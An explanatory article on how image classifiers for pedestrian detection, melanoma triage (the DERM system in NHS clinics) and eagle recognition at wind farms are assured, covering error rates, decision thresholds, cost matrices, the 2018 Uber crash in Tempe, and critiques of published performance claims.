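# Assuring image classifiers for pedestrian detection, melanoma diagnosis and animal recognition

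## What image classifiers do in cars, skin clinics and animal detection

An image classifier is a trained computer model that assigns an image, or part of one, to a class and gives every class a score. Carmakers use classifiers to find pedestrians ahead of the car, hospitals use them to sort photographs of suspicious moles, and ecologists and wind-farm operators use them to recognise animals. A wrong label can do real damage, so anyone who uses a classifier needs assurance, which is justified confidence, before and during use, that the system is acceptably safe. People disagree about how to get that confidence, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing what happens between the camera and the decision.

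### From pixels to an action

A computer stores a photograph of a mole as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue. A frame of high-definition video has 1920 × 1080 pixels, and so over six million numbers, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Engineers usually shrink or crop the picture before doing anything else with it. The numbers then pass through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with very many adjustable parameters.

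Training sets those parameters using example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is an image and each y is its correct label. Developers assume that some function f gives the correct label for every image, but nobody can write f down, so the training procedure searches for a function h that approximates it. A loss function measures how far h's outputs are from the labels, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The goal is for h to work on images outside the training set, but a small loss on the training examples does not guarantee that.

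The network outputs one score per class. For this mole, the scores might be 0.90 for benign, 0.05 for an atypical mole, 0.04 for melanoma and 0.01 for everything else (the numbers are invented). They add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but 0.90 means "right nine times in ten" only if somebody has compared the scores with what the moles turned out to be and found that they match. This agreement is called calibration.

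The designer has to add a rule, normally a threshold, to turn the scores into a decision. The rule "take the highest score" classifies this mole as benign, while "flag anything with a melanoma score above 0.03" sends it to a dermatologist on the same scores. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also flags more harmless moles. The network cannot judge which mistake is worse, so the designer has to do so when setting the threshold.

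Clinics use DERM, a system from the London company Skin Analytics, to classify skin lesions. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on new treatments and devices, describes seven classes, from melanoma to benign. If a lesion has features of more than one class, DERM assigns the most severe. Patients whose lesions are labelled benign leave the urgent cancer pathway with written advice on what to watch for. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

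### Detectors, and why a car gets many looks

A mole fills its photograph, but a pedestrian may take up only a few dozen pixels at the edge of a street scene, which may contain several pedestrians or none. Pedestrian detection therefore needs a detector, a model that both locates objects and classifies them. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer, explains that a detector outputs a rectangular box, a category and a confidence score for each object. Paterson and colleagues split the work into two steps, finding the boxes and then labelling what is in them. Some detectors do both at once, but the split makes it easier to see what can go wrong. The detector may draw no box around a person, put the box in the wrong place, or put it in the right place but give it the wrong label, such as "lamp post".

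A car's detector also sees the same object in many frames. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements for an example stop sign detector: it must find the sign in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres, report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second would capture about 170 pictures of the sign, and missing one in twenty would matter little. At the same frame rate, false reports in 1% of frames would mean a phantom stop sign roughly every three seconds, and a car that braked for each would be undriveable. The software that processes the detector's output therefore keeps a running list of objects and updates its estimate of what is there as the frames come in.

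This arithmetic is reassuring only if errors in different frames are independent. A pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark hedge is likely to be missed in frame after frame for the same reason, so 170 frames are little better than one. This is one reason to add other sensors. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) do not need daylight, and a car can compare their readings with the camera's before it acts.

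A skin classifier works from one or a few photographs, with no second kind of sensor. The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral, which leaves time for a nurse to retake a blurred picture and a dermatologist to look again. But once a lesion has been labelled benign and the patient has gone home, it may not be examined again unless the patient notices a change and comes back.

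### Counting the mistakes

A classifier that looks for something dangerous can miss it when it is there (a false negative) or report it when it is not (a false positive, or false alarm). According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report, truckers told US regulators about false alarms in which emergency brakes had come on for the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend.

According to NICE, 6% of urgent skin referrals prove to be cancer. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier applied to 1,000 patients referred this way.

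| | Classifier flags | Classifier clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 57 | 3 (misses) | 60 |
| No cancer | 282 (false alarms) | 658 | 940 |
| Total | 339 | 661 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the classifier finds, here 57 out of 60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 658 out of 940, or 70%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are free of cancer, here 658 out of 661, or 99.5%.

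That last figure matters to a cleared patient, but it is easily misread because it depends on how common the disease is. A rule that cleared all 1,000 patients without looking at any photographs would have a negative predictive value of 94%. In a clinic where 200 patients in 1,000 have cancer, the invented classifier would miss 10 of them and correctly clear 560 of the other 800, so its negative predictive value would fall to 98.2%. The risk that a cleared patient has cancer would rise from about 1 in 220 to 1 in 57, though the classifier is the same. Skin Analytics reports that DERM rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time, a company figure repeated in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). This appears to be a negative predictive value, so a reader needs the sensitivity and the cancer rate to interpret it.

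Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide. The rule that tells every patient in the table they are clear is right for 94% of them but finds no cancer, while the classifier that finds 57 of the 60 cancers is right for only 71.5%.

Specificity is hard to calculate for detectors because there is no natural way to count the non-pedestrians in a street, so engineers count false alarms per frame, per hour or per mile instead. Fraunhofer warns that a single score averaged over a whole test set reveals little about a detector's weak points. For example, if a detector misses 9 of 900 pedestrians by day and 21 of 100 at night, its overall sensitivity is 97%, but its sensitivity at night is 79%.

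### The three uses in late 2026

Most people encounter pedestrian detectors in automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car if the human driver does not. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out what the US road-safety regulator will require of new cars and light trucks. The pedestrian function must work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. On the test track the car may not touch the pedestrian mannequin, and NHTSA refused manufacturers' requests to allow contact at low speed or to let a car pass by avoiding contact in only some runs, such as five out of seven. The rule also includes two tests for false activation and requires the car to warn its driver when a fault or a blocked sensor takes the system below the standard. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* notes that the tests cover daylight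 and darkness. These requirements apply to the braking system as a whole, and the rule sets no score for the detector inside it.

Carmakers were to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, announces a proposal, not yet final, to extend the deadline to September 2031. Emergency braking is already standard on almost all new light vehicles, but in the regulator's preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

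A driverless taxi has no driver to compensate when the detector misses a pedestrian. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, had opened its service to the public in 14 US cities by early September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) uses ride counts from California's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. At that volume, even very rare detector errors will occur.

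Skin-lesion triage starts with a dermoscopic image, a magnified photograph that clinic staff take with a special lens fitted to a smartphone. British dermatology services are short of dermatologists and receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected cancer. In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM, an AI system for detecting skin cancer, for three years on condition that its manufacturer gathers more evidence. NICE left the recommendation unchanged at its last review in March 2026. DERM can discharge patients from the urgent pathway without a clinician looking at the image. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* explains that people with black or brown skin get an additional review by a health professional, because skin cancer is rarer among them and DERM's performance is less certain.

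Stanciuc reported that 25 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) were using DERM by October 2026, when a rollout began to all 18 trusts in South East England, adding an area of 9 million people. In June, Skin Analytics had announced a version that works from an ordinary smartphone photograph, with no special lens. Results from dermoscopic images do not automatically apply to these photographs, although Skin Analytics (2026) presents the new version as making the same autonomous decision in a more convenient place.

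Animal recognition covers more varied jobs. Some roadside systems detect deer or elk and light up a warning sign for drivers. At some wind farms, cameras follow large birds, and the operator's software slows or stops a turbine when the classifier labels an approaching bird as a protected species. Like pedestrian detection in cars, both uses involve a stream of frames and only seconds to make a physical response. Wildlife cameras are closer to the skin clinic. A motion sensor triggers a still photograph, often because wind has moved the grass, and the classifier sets aside pictures without animals and suggests a species for the rest. The results are rarely urgent, and because the photographs are kept, an ecologist can correct a label months later.

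### Why nobody can write the specification

Engineers have long experience of assuring ordinary software. They write down what the program must do, such as "light the warning lamp when the sensor is blocked". A programmer turns that into code, and testers check the code against each requirement. If the lamp fails to light, a reviewer can find the faulty line.

This fails for pedestrian detectors because "pedestrian" is too hard to define. A definition in terms of pixel values would have to include people on crutches, people pushing bicycles, a child half hidden by a parked van and somebody in a carnival costume, but exclude statues and the figures on bus-stop posters. Developers can narrow the task. Fraunhofer suggests limiting a detector to people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, three to fifty metres away and less than half hidden. Such limits help define where the detector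 should work, but they don't define a pedestrian, and they can exclude cases that matter, such as a person who has fallen in the road and may well be less than 50 centimetres high.

"Melanoma" is harder still, because it is defined by what a pathologist sees in tissue under a microscope, not by what a photograph shows. Some melanomas look like harmless moles from the outside.

Paterson and colleagues write that representative data sets replace detailed software specifications. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the requirements, and it is easy to overlook. If the training images include no wheelchair users, the network has no examples from which to learn that wheelchair users are pedestrians, and a reviewer cannot find the omission by reading the code. Testing is also less informative. With ordinary code, an engineer can often infer from the tested values how the program will handle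 the values between them. A neural network can change its answer after a change to the image that a person would barely notice, so correct answers on a million test images do not by themselves show that it will classify the next one correctly.

Developers can still specify how often the system may be wrong, as the stop-sign requirements do. Such a specification is useful, but it depends on somebody having already chosen test pictures that resemble those the system will process and labelled them correctly.

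In rejection, also called abstention, the classifier or a monitor beside it withholds an answer, for example because the photograph is blurred or unlike anything in the training data. Handover passes the decision to a person. In a clinic, a doctor or nurse reviews the image. In an ordinary car, the decision goes to the driver, who must already be paying attention or must start to. A driverless taxi can send a question to a remote assistant, who sees the scene through its cameras. Wildlife photographs go to an image reviewer, who usually has no deadline.

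There are four competing views on what should justify trust in such a system. The first is that measured performance is enough, provided the classifier does at least as well as the people or methods it replaces on the kinds of cases it will encounter in use. The second is that trust requires a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions, with test results as only part of the evidence. The third is that the classifier must be able to decline to classify an image, because no test set covers everything and a forced answer on an unfamiliar image is the most dangerous kind. The fourth is that a person must make the decision wherever a mistake could cause death or serious harm, however well the classifier performs.

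## What a wrong label costs

How much assurance a classifier needs depends on how much harm its mistakes do, and the number of mistakes is a poor measure of that harm. *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a year of labels from IdentiFlight, a commercial camera system, at a wind farm in California. Raptor biologists reviewed the same pictures and decided which showed eagles. In the summer of 2018, IdentiFlight used measured features such as wingspan and colour, and 85% of its labels were right. An update in September added a neural network, and accuracy rose to 94% over the next six weeks. But the share of eagle pictures it labelled as something else also rose, from 9% to 31%.

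Accuracy rose because the system mislabelled only 4% of pictures of other birds and objects as eagles, down from 15%, and those pictures outnumbered pictures of eagles by more than ten to one. The season had also changed, so the update may not explain the whole difference.

### From the label to the harm

If a car's detector misses a pedestrian and nothing else catches the error, the car hits a person. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes hard for nothing. This usually only jolts the people inside, but on a motorway with a lorry following too closely, it can cause a serious crash. Drivers who have had several false alarms may also switch the system off, and engineers who receive complaints may make it less sensitive, and either way the car will then hit people it could have avoided.

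When a classifier in a skin clinic misses a melanoma, the patient goes home and the tumour keeps growing. Li, Bedros and colleagues (2026), in *MDSkin-Net*, call early detection critical for survival, so the harm depends largely on how soon somebody looks at the lesion again. A false alarm first takes up a dermatologist's time, because in the NHS pathway a dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM flags. If the dermatologist cannot rule out cancer either, the patient has a biopsy, which means a local anaesthetic, a small wound, a scar and an anxious wait for the result. This does much less harm than a late melanoma diagnosis, but it happens to many more people.

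If a roadside detector misses a deer, the warning sign stays dark and the next driver may hit the animal. A collision with an animal as heavy as an elk can also kill the driver. A false alarm lights the sign when the road is empty. The first one does no harm, but drivers who repeatedly see the sign lit and no animal have less and less reason to slow down.

At a wind farm, a missed eagle may fly into the blades. McClure, Rolek and colleagues found in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (2022) that eagle deaths at a site in Wyoming fell by 85% after IdentiFlight began stopping turbines, a drop of about five eagles a year relative to a control site. Their earlier analysis of the same site, *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2021), stressed that some eagles still died. A correct label can also come too late because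 a turbine needs time to slow down, so the German prototype in *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) was meant to recognise red kites up to 800 metres away.

Over the year that Duerr and colleagues studied, IdentiFlight issued 850 orders to stop a wind turbine for an eagle and 5,439 for something else, mostly ravens, which is about six false alarms for each correct one. (The orders were virtual, and no turbine stopped.) The system labelled 85% of non-eagle pictures correctly, but one winter survey had counted more than 140 ravens for every golden eagle in the deserts of southern California, and even a small error rate on a very common bird produces many errors. The unnecessary stops would have totalled 301 hours across 21 turbines, or about 14 hours per turbine, which is less than 0.2% of the year. Stopping and restarting would also have added wear. Whether the stops are justified depends on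 how much a dead eagle matters compared with an idle turbine, which the classifier's error rates don't measure.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

A cost matrix makes the comparison explicit by giving a number to each combination of true class and assigned label. In the example below, for a skin clinic, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a correct answer as 0. The 20 for a missed melanoma is an invented figure.

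| | Classifier flags | Classifier clears |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0 | 20 |
| No cancer | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that a lesion has probability p of being cancer. Write F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss. Flagging the lesion is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Clearing it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

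(1 − p) × F < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If flagging a harmless lesion costs 1 and clearing a cancer costs 20, the clinic should flag a lesion when its chance of being cancer is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. For a lesion with a 4% chance, clearing has an expected cost of 0.04 × 20 = 0.80 and flagging has an expected cost of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, so the clinic should clear it. At 6%, the expected costs are 1.20 for clearing and 0.94 for flagging, so the clinic should flag it. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so multiplying both by a thousand would give the same threshold.

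Any threshold, even one that nobody chose deliberately, implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and reversing the formula gives that ratio. A threshold t makes sense if a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic that picks whichever of "cancer" and "no cancer" is more likely has a threshold of 50%, so it treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded referral. The 3% threshold mentioned in the previous section implies that a miss is about 32 times as bad.

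Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Take the previous section's 1,000 hypothetical patients, of whom 60 have cancer, and count each miss as 20 false alarms. The classifier there had 282 false alarms and 3 misses, for a total harm of 282 + 3 × 20 = 342. Flagging everybody produces 940 false alarms, for a total of 940, and clearing everybody produces 60 misses, for a total of 60 × 20 = 1,200. Clearing everybody therefore does the most harm of the three options, even though it has the highest accuracy, at 94%.

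All this assumes that p is a real probability. The stop orders in California required a confidence of more than 89% that the bird was an eagle. If that figure were a real probability, the threshold would imply that a needless stop is about eight times as bad as ignoring an eagle, which would be strange for a buyer who wanted to protect eagles. Part of the explanation is that most eagles near a turbine don't hit it, so ignoring one is, on average, only a fraction as bad as killing one. But the confidence figures were also badly wrong for the birds that triggered stop orders. Of the 6,289 orders that the biologists could check, only 850, or 13.5%, were for eagles.

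Operators can make the same trade without changing the classifier. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines* describes a site where IdentiFlight triggers a stop if an eagle comes within an inner radius of the turbine, or within an outer radius on a course that would soon take it into the blades. In August 2018 the inner radius went down from 200 to 150 metres, the outer radius from 400 to 350 metres, and the warning time from 30 to 10 seconds. Eagles could then come closer before a turbine stopped, regardless of the classifier's error rates.

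The 20 is the hardest number to justify. No experiment can measure it, because setting it means comparing different kinds of harm to different people. One patient has the missed melanoma and others have the unnecessary scars. The wind-farm company pays for idle turbines, but it pays for dead eagles only if a regulator makes it. The matrix can be extended, for instance with a column for refusing to answer, but someone still has to supply the figures.

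### Changing labels and delayed braking in Tempe

Engineers at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had to weigh misses against false alarms when they designed self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table gives the label the system assigned to the woman at each moment and the path it predicted for her.

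| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
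| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected an object at her position 5.6 seconds before impact, but the way it used labels undermined its prediction of her path. It predicted where an object would go from the object's earlier positions and from a goal attached to its label. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each time her label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

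A correct label might have helped somewhat, but the designers had not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough. Uber's cars had by then driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing mid-block.

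The software labelled the pedestrian a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her. Three tenths of a second later, the label changed back to "bicycle" and the software predicted that her path would cross in front of the car. Steering around her was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have helped. But when the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the operator. At nearly 70 km/h, the car covered about 19 metres in that second. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

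After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car struck her at 63 km/h.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

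Uber's design thus prioritised avoiding false alarms and relied on a human operator to deal with misses. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, and said that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

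Uber's worry about false alarms may have been reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. Needless braking can cause this kind of crash, but the accident report does not show how many of the 25 began that way. After the death, Uber removed the delay, allowed sharper braking and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, a much easier setting than Tempe.

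A test that counted wrong labels would have given little warning of this. Labelling a woman with a bicycle "bicycle" became dangerous because the system assigned her a goal based on the label, discarded her earlier positions when the label changed, and suppressed braking. On its own, the error looks mild, since a car should avoid both. A consistently wrong label might have done less harm, because the system could have built up a record of her movement.

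### Dangerous errors and "non-human" errors

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) cites the Tempe death as an example of a "non-human" error, a failure to recognise a woman crossing at night with a bicycle. This simplifies the case, since much else went wrong, but it leads to a sensible proposal. Standard training penalises a classifier according to the score it gave the correct class, regardless of which wrong class it chose. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates sort the errors by severity and try to correct the severe ones automatically, without retraining the original classifier.

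They first divide the classes into two groups. For pets, the groups are 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. For skin lesions, they are four benign classes and three malignant ones. An error within a group, such as mistaking a Siberian husky for a malamute, counts as "human-like". An error across groups, such as mistaking a cat for a dog or a malignant lesion for a benign one, counts as "non-human".

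The correction has three stages. An ordinary image classifier first labels the image. A second model uses the classifier's scores to predict whether the label is wrong. If it predicts an error, a third model uses the same scores to predict whether the error is human-like or non-human. The system keeps the label if the predicted error is human-like and switches to the highest-scoring class in the other group if it is non-human. Suppose a lesion scores 0.45 for melanoma and 0.40 for an ordinary mole, and the two added models predict a non-human error. The system changes the label from "melanoma" to "mole", which fixes the error if the lesion is a mole but misses a melanoma if the first label was right.

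The skin test used 1,512 magnified photographs from a public collection, ISIC 2018. Non-human errors fell from 220 to 145, which is the 34.1% reduction in dangerous errors that the paper's abstract reports, and the share of lesions placed in the right group rose from 85.5% to 90.4%. On 18,500 pet photographs from the web, non-human errors fell by 7.7%. On microscope images of prostate tissue they fell by 12.6%. Splitting each total by the direction of the error changes the picture considerably. (The corrected figure for cats labelled as dogs comes from subtraction.)

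| Images | Error | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Cat labelled as dog | 848 | 705 |
| Pets | Dog labelled as cat | 995 | 997 |
| Skin | Benign labelled as malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin | Malignant labelled as benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate | Benign labelled as malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate | Malignant labelled as benign | 136 | 115 |

On skin lesions, the correction roughly halved the false alarms and slightly increased the misses, by three. An increase that small in a single test set could easily be chance, but there is no sign that misses fell. Yet most people told that dangerous errors fell by a third would think this meant misses.

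If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 20, as before, the correction lowers the weighted total of errors for skin lesions by 1.2%, from 153 + 67 × 20 = 1,493 to 75 + 70 × 20 = 1,475. It removed 78 false alarms but added 3 misses, so it does net harm if a miss is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic with a 3% threshold, which implies a ratio of 32, would be better off without it. On the prostate images, the weighted total falls by 15%, from 2,775 to 2,352. The overall reduction in errors was smaller there but did far more good, because most of the errors removed were missed cancers.

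Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates interpret the skin results differently, calling the rise in human-like errors from 94 to 105 a good sign. They say the system caught severe errors, such as malignant lesions labelled benign, and moved those it could not fully correct to another class in the right group. Their breakdown contradicts this for malignant lesions. The number given the wrong malignant label fell from 30 to 27, while the number labelled benign rose by three. The whole increase in human-like errors and all 64 additional correct diagnoses were among benign lesions. Those diagnoses are useful because fewer healthy people would go on to a biopsy, but none of them identified a cancer.

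It's also unclear that the job needs three models. Both added models work only from the first classifier's scores, not the image, so in effect they are an elaborate rule for turning scores into a decision. The obvious alternative is to add up the malignant scores and flag the lesion if the sum exceeds a threshold based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates leave cost-sensitive training and adjustable thresholds to future work. They compare their system with a two-class version of the same network, but only on accuracy (90.4% against 89.4%) and a correlation score, neither of which gives a miss more weight than a false alarm.

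The term "non-human" suits confusion between cats and dogs, which few people mix up, but it doesn't suit errors on skin lesions. Doctors also mistake melanomas for harmless moles, which is one reason they send tissue to a pathologist. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates concede that humans make some of these errors and reply that the method still targets harmful ones. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means that the term describes how severe an error is, not whether a person would have made it.

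Class names alone don't show whether people would make the same errors as a classifier, so finding out requires testing people. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) compared two face-recognition systems with paid volunteers at judging whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They define a human-like error as one that people also tend to make on the same task. The volunteers rarely mistook two different people for the same person, so a system that often does so is making errors that are not human-like.

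People can make severe errors. REWI's *Identiflight Result Summary* (2018) describes a test in which human observers were significantly worse than IdentiFlight at recognising eagles, though better at recognising birds that were not eagles. People readily miss eagles, and that is the mistake that can kill the bird. A classifier's error can also be severe even when it counts as human-like. If the classifier labels a melanoma as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that seldom spreads, the error counts as mild because the lesion stays in the malignant group. But a clinic that relied on the label might treat the patient less urgently than a melanoma requires.

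## The view that measured performance is enough

Supporters of the first view judge a classifier by what happens to the people and animals it should protect. A patient whose melanoma goes unnoticed suffers from the delay whether or not an engineer can explain the error. So they consider a system good enough if it does at least as well in real use as the people it replaces, even if nobody understands how it works. Hospitals already judge dermatologists this way, trusting them because of their training and results although nobody can inspect how their brains work.

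Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the road-safety offices of US states, takes this position on driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he calls for "progress, not perfection" and wants people to judge the cars on data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video. He compares them with the human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year on US roads. For skin cancer, the case comes mainly from Skin Analytics, the maker of DERM. The programme of the health conference Vitalis (2026) announces a talk by the company's Dr Kalsi with the claim that autonomous AI is about as accurate as consultant dermatologists.

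Supporters add that delay also does harm. In October 2023, more than a quarter of patients in England with suspected skin cancer waited over four weeks from urgent referral to diagnosis, according to *Multi-centre prospective clinical performance analysis of an Artificial Intelligence* by Brewer, Salehi and colleagues. For cars, Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

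### DERM's results in NHS clinics

DERM's published results are good, but not as good as early headlines suggested. EADV's *Delving deeper into the potential of AI* (2023), a notice from a European dermatology congress, reported that the software found every melanoma among 22,356 patients with suspected skin cancer, and 99.5% of all skin cancers. A later conference poster, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, gives sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for five groups of cancerous and pre-cancerous lesions. All its authors work for Skin Analytics.

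Between July 2021 and October 2022, DERM assessed 8,571 lesions at two NHS hospitals that later received a confirmed diagnosis. In the peer-reviewed results, it found 95% to 100% of the melanomas. The older of two software versions correctly cleared 41% to 49% of benign lesions, and the newer one cleared 70% to 73%.

If DERM flags a lesion and a surgeon removes it, a pathologist can determine whether it is cancer. But patients whose lesions DERM clears usually go home without a biopsy, so a missed cancer is counted only if somebody finds it later. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting patients whose doctors have already chosen a lesion for biopsy. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues did this with a version called DERM+, and HealthDay (2026) reported in April that its accuracy was high. However, lesions that worry a doctor enough to remove them are not typical of those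 examined in a triage clinic.

Much of this evidence comes from Skin Analytics' own staff. The company also says that independent research has shown DERM to be at least as good as a face-to-face dermatologist, and cites an evaluation by the consultancy Edge Health. Its website compares DERM with dermatologists, citing an independent analysis of 33,693 lesions (835 of them melanomas) and a review of earlier studies of consultants. This comparison appears to set DERM's results on one group of patients against dermatologists' results on others, which is weaker evidence than testing both on the same lesions.

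An evaluation published by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership in south-east England, found that DERM worked accurately and safely and freed consultants' time. But it had only limited data on the impact of missed cancers, the outcome patients have most reason to fear, which is a serious gap for an argument that rests on outcomes.

The most direct evidence on software that discharges patients on its own came in autumn 2026, when Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented results for 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. HealthDay (2026) covered the study in October without naming the software, but gave its regulatory class as Class III. Skin Analytics says that DERM is the only skin cancer system in that class.

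The software first checked that each picture was a dermoscopic image of adequate quality, then gave priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. Patients with benign labels went home, and a remote dermatologist assessed the high-risk cases, as in the DERM pathway described earlier. When asked, 86% of patients consented to a decision by the software alone.

| Share of patients | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
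| Software would discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Software did discharge, after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Remote dermatologist also discharged | 24% | 25% |

The exclusions matter for predicting savings elsewhere. Of the patients whom the software would have discharged, the exclusions kept about one in six in the pathway at the first site and more than one in five at the second. Even so, Thomas and colleagues estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face appointments, or about 20 minutes per patient. Routine follow-up fell to 12% of patients, from 27% when a remote dermatologist worked without the software. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in face-to-face care.

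A lower biopsy rate could mean fewer unnecessary operations, but it could also mean that the software's patients had less suspicious moles or that some cancers went unnoticed. HealthDay mentions no random assignment that would rule out a difference in the moles. It describes false negatives as rare without giving a number, and reports no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". That follow-up may be short, because *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World’s First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, which Thomas wrote with Zaman and Fearfield, dates the start of autonomous use in one NHS pathway to December 2024, less than two years before the Vienna congress. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, paid for part of the study.

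### How many cancers a pathway would miss

A rough calculation shows what these percentages mean for patients. Its inputs come from different sources and different groups of patients, so it is an illustration and not an estimate for any real clinic. With NICE's cancer rate of 6%, 1,000 urgent referrals include 60 cancers. Skin Analytics says that up to a third of urgent referrals could safely go home at triage, which is about 333 patients. If the 99.5% that the company reports for ruling out cancer is a negative predictive value, then

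missed cancers = 333 × (1 − 0.995) ≈ 1.7

sensitivity = (60 − 1.7) / 60 ≈ 97%.

The pathway would miss one or two cancers per 1,000 referrals. Sending home 333 patients at random would miss about 20.

The sensitivity in this example depends on the assumed cancer rate. Skin Analytics reports more than 25,000 cancers among more than 250,000 patients, a rate of about 10%. With 100 cancers per 1,000 patients and the same 1.7 misses, sensitivity would be 98.3%, close to the 98% the company claims, so its figures are consistent with one another. But in a clinic with fewer cancers, the same 99.5% would correspond to a lower sensitivity.

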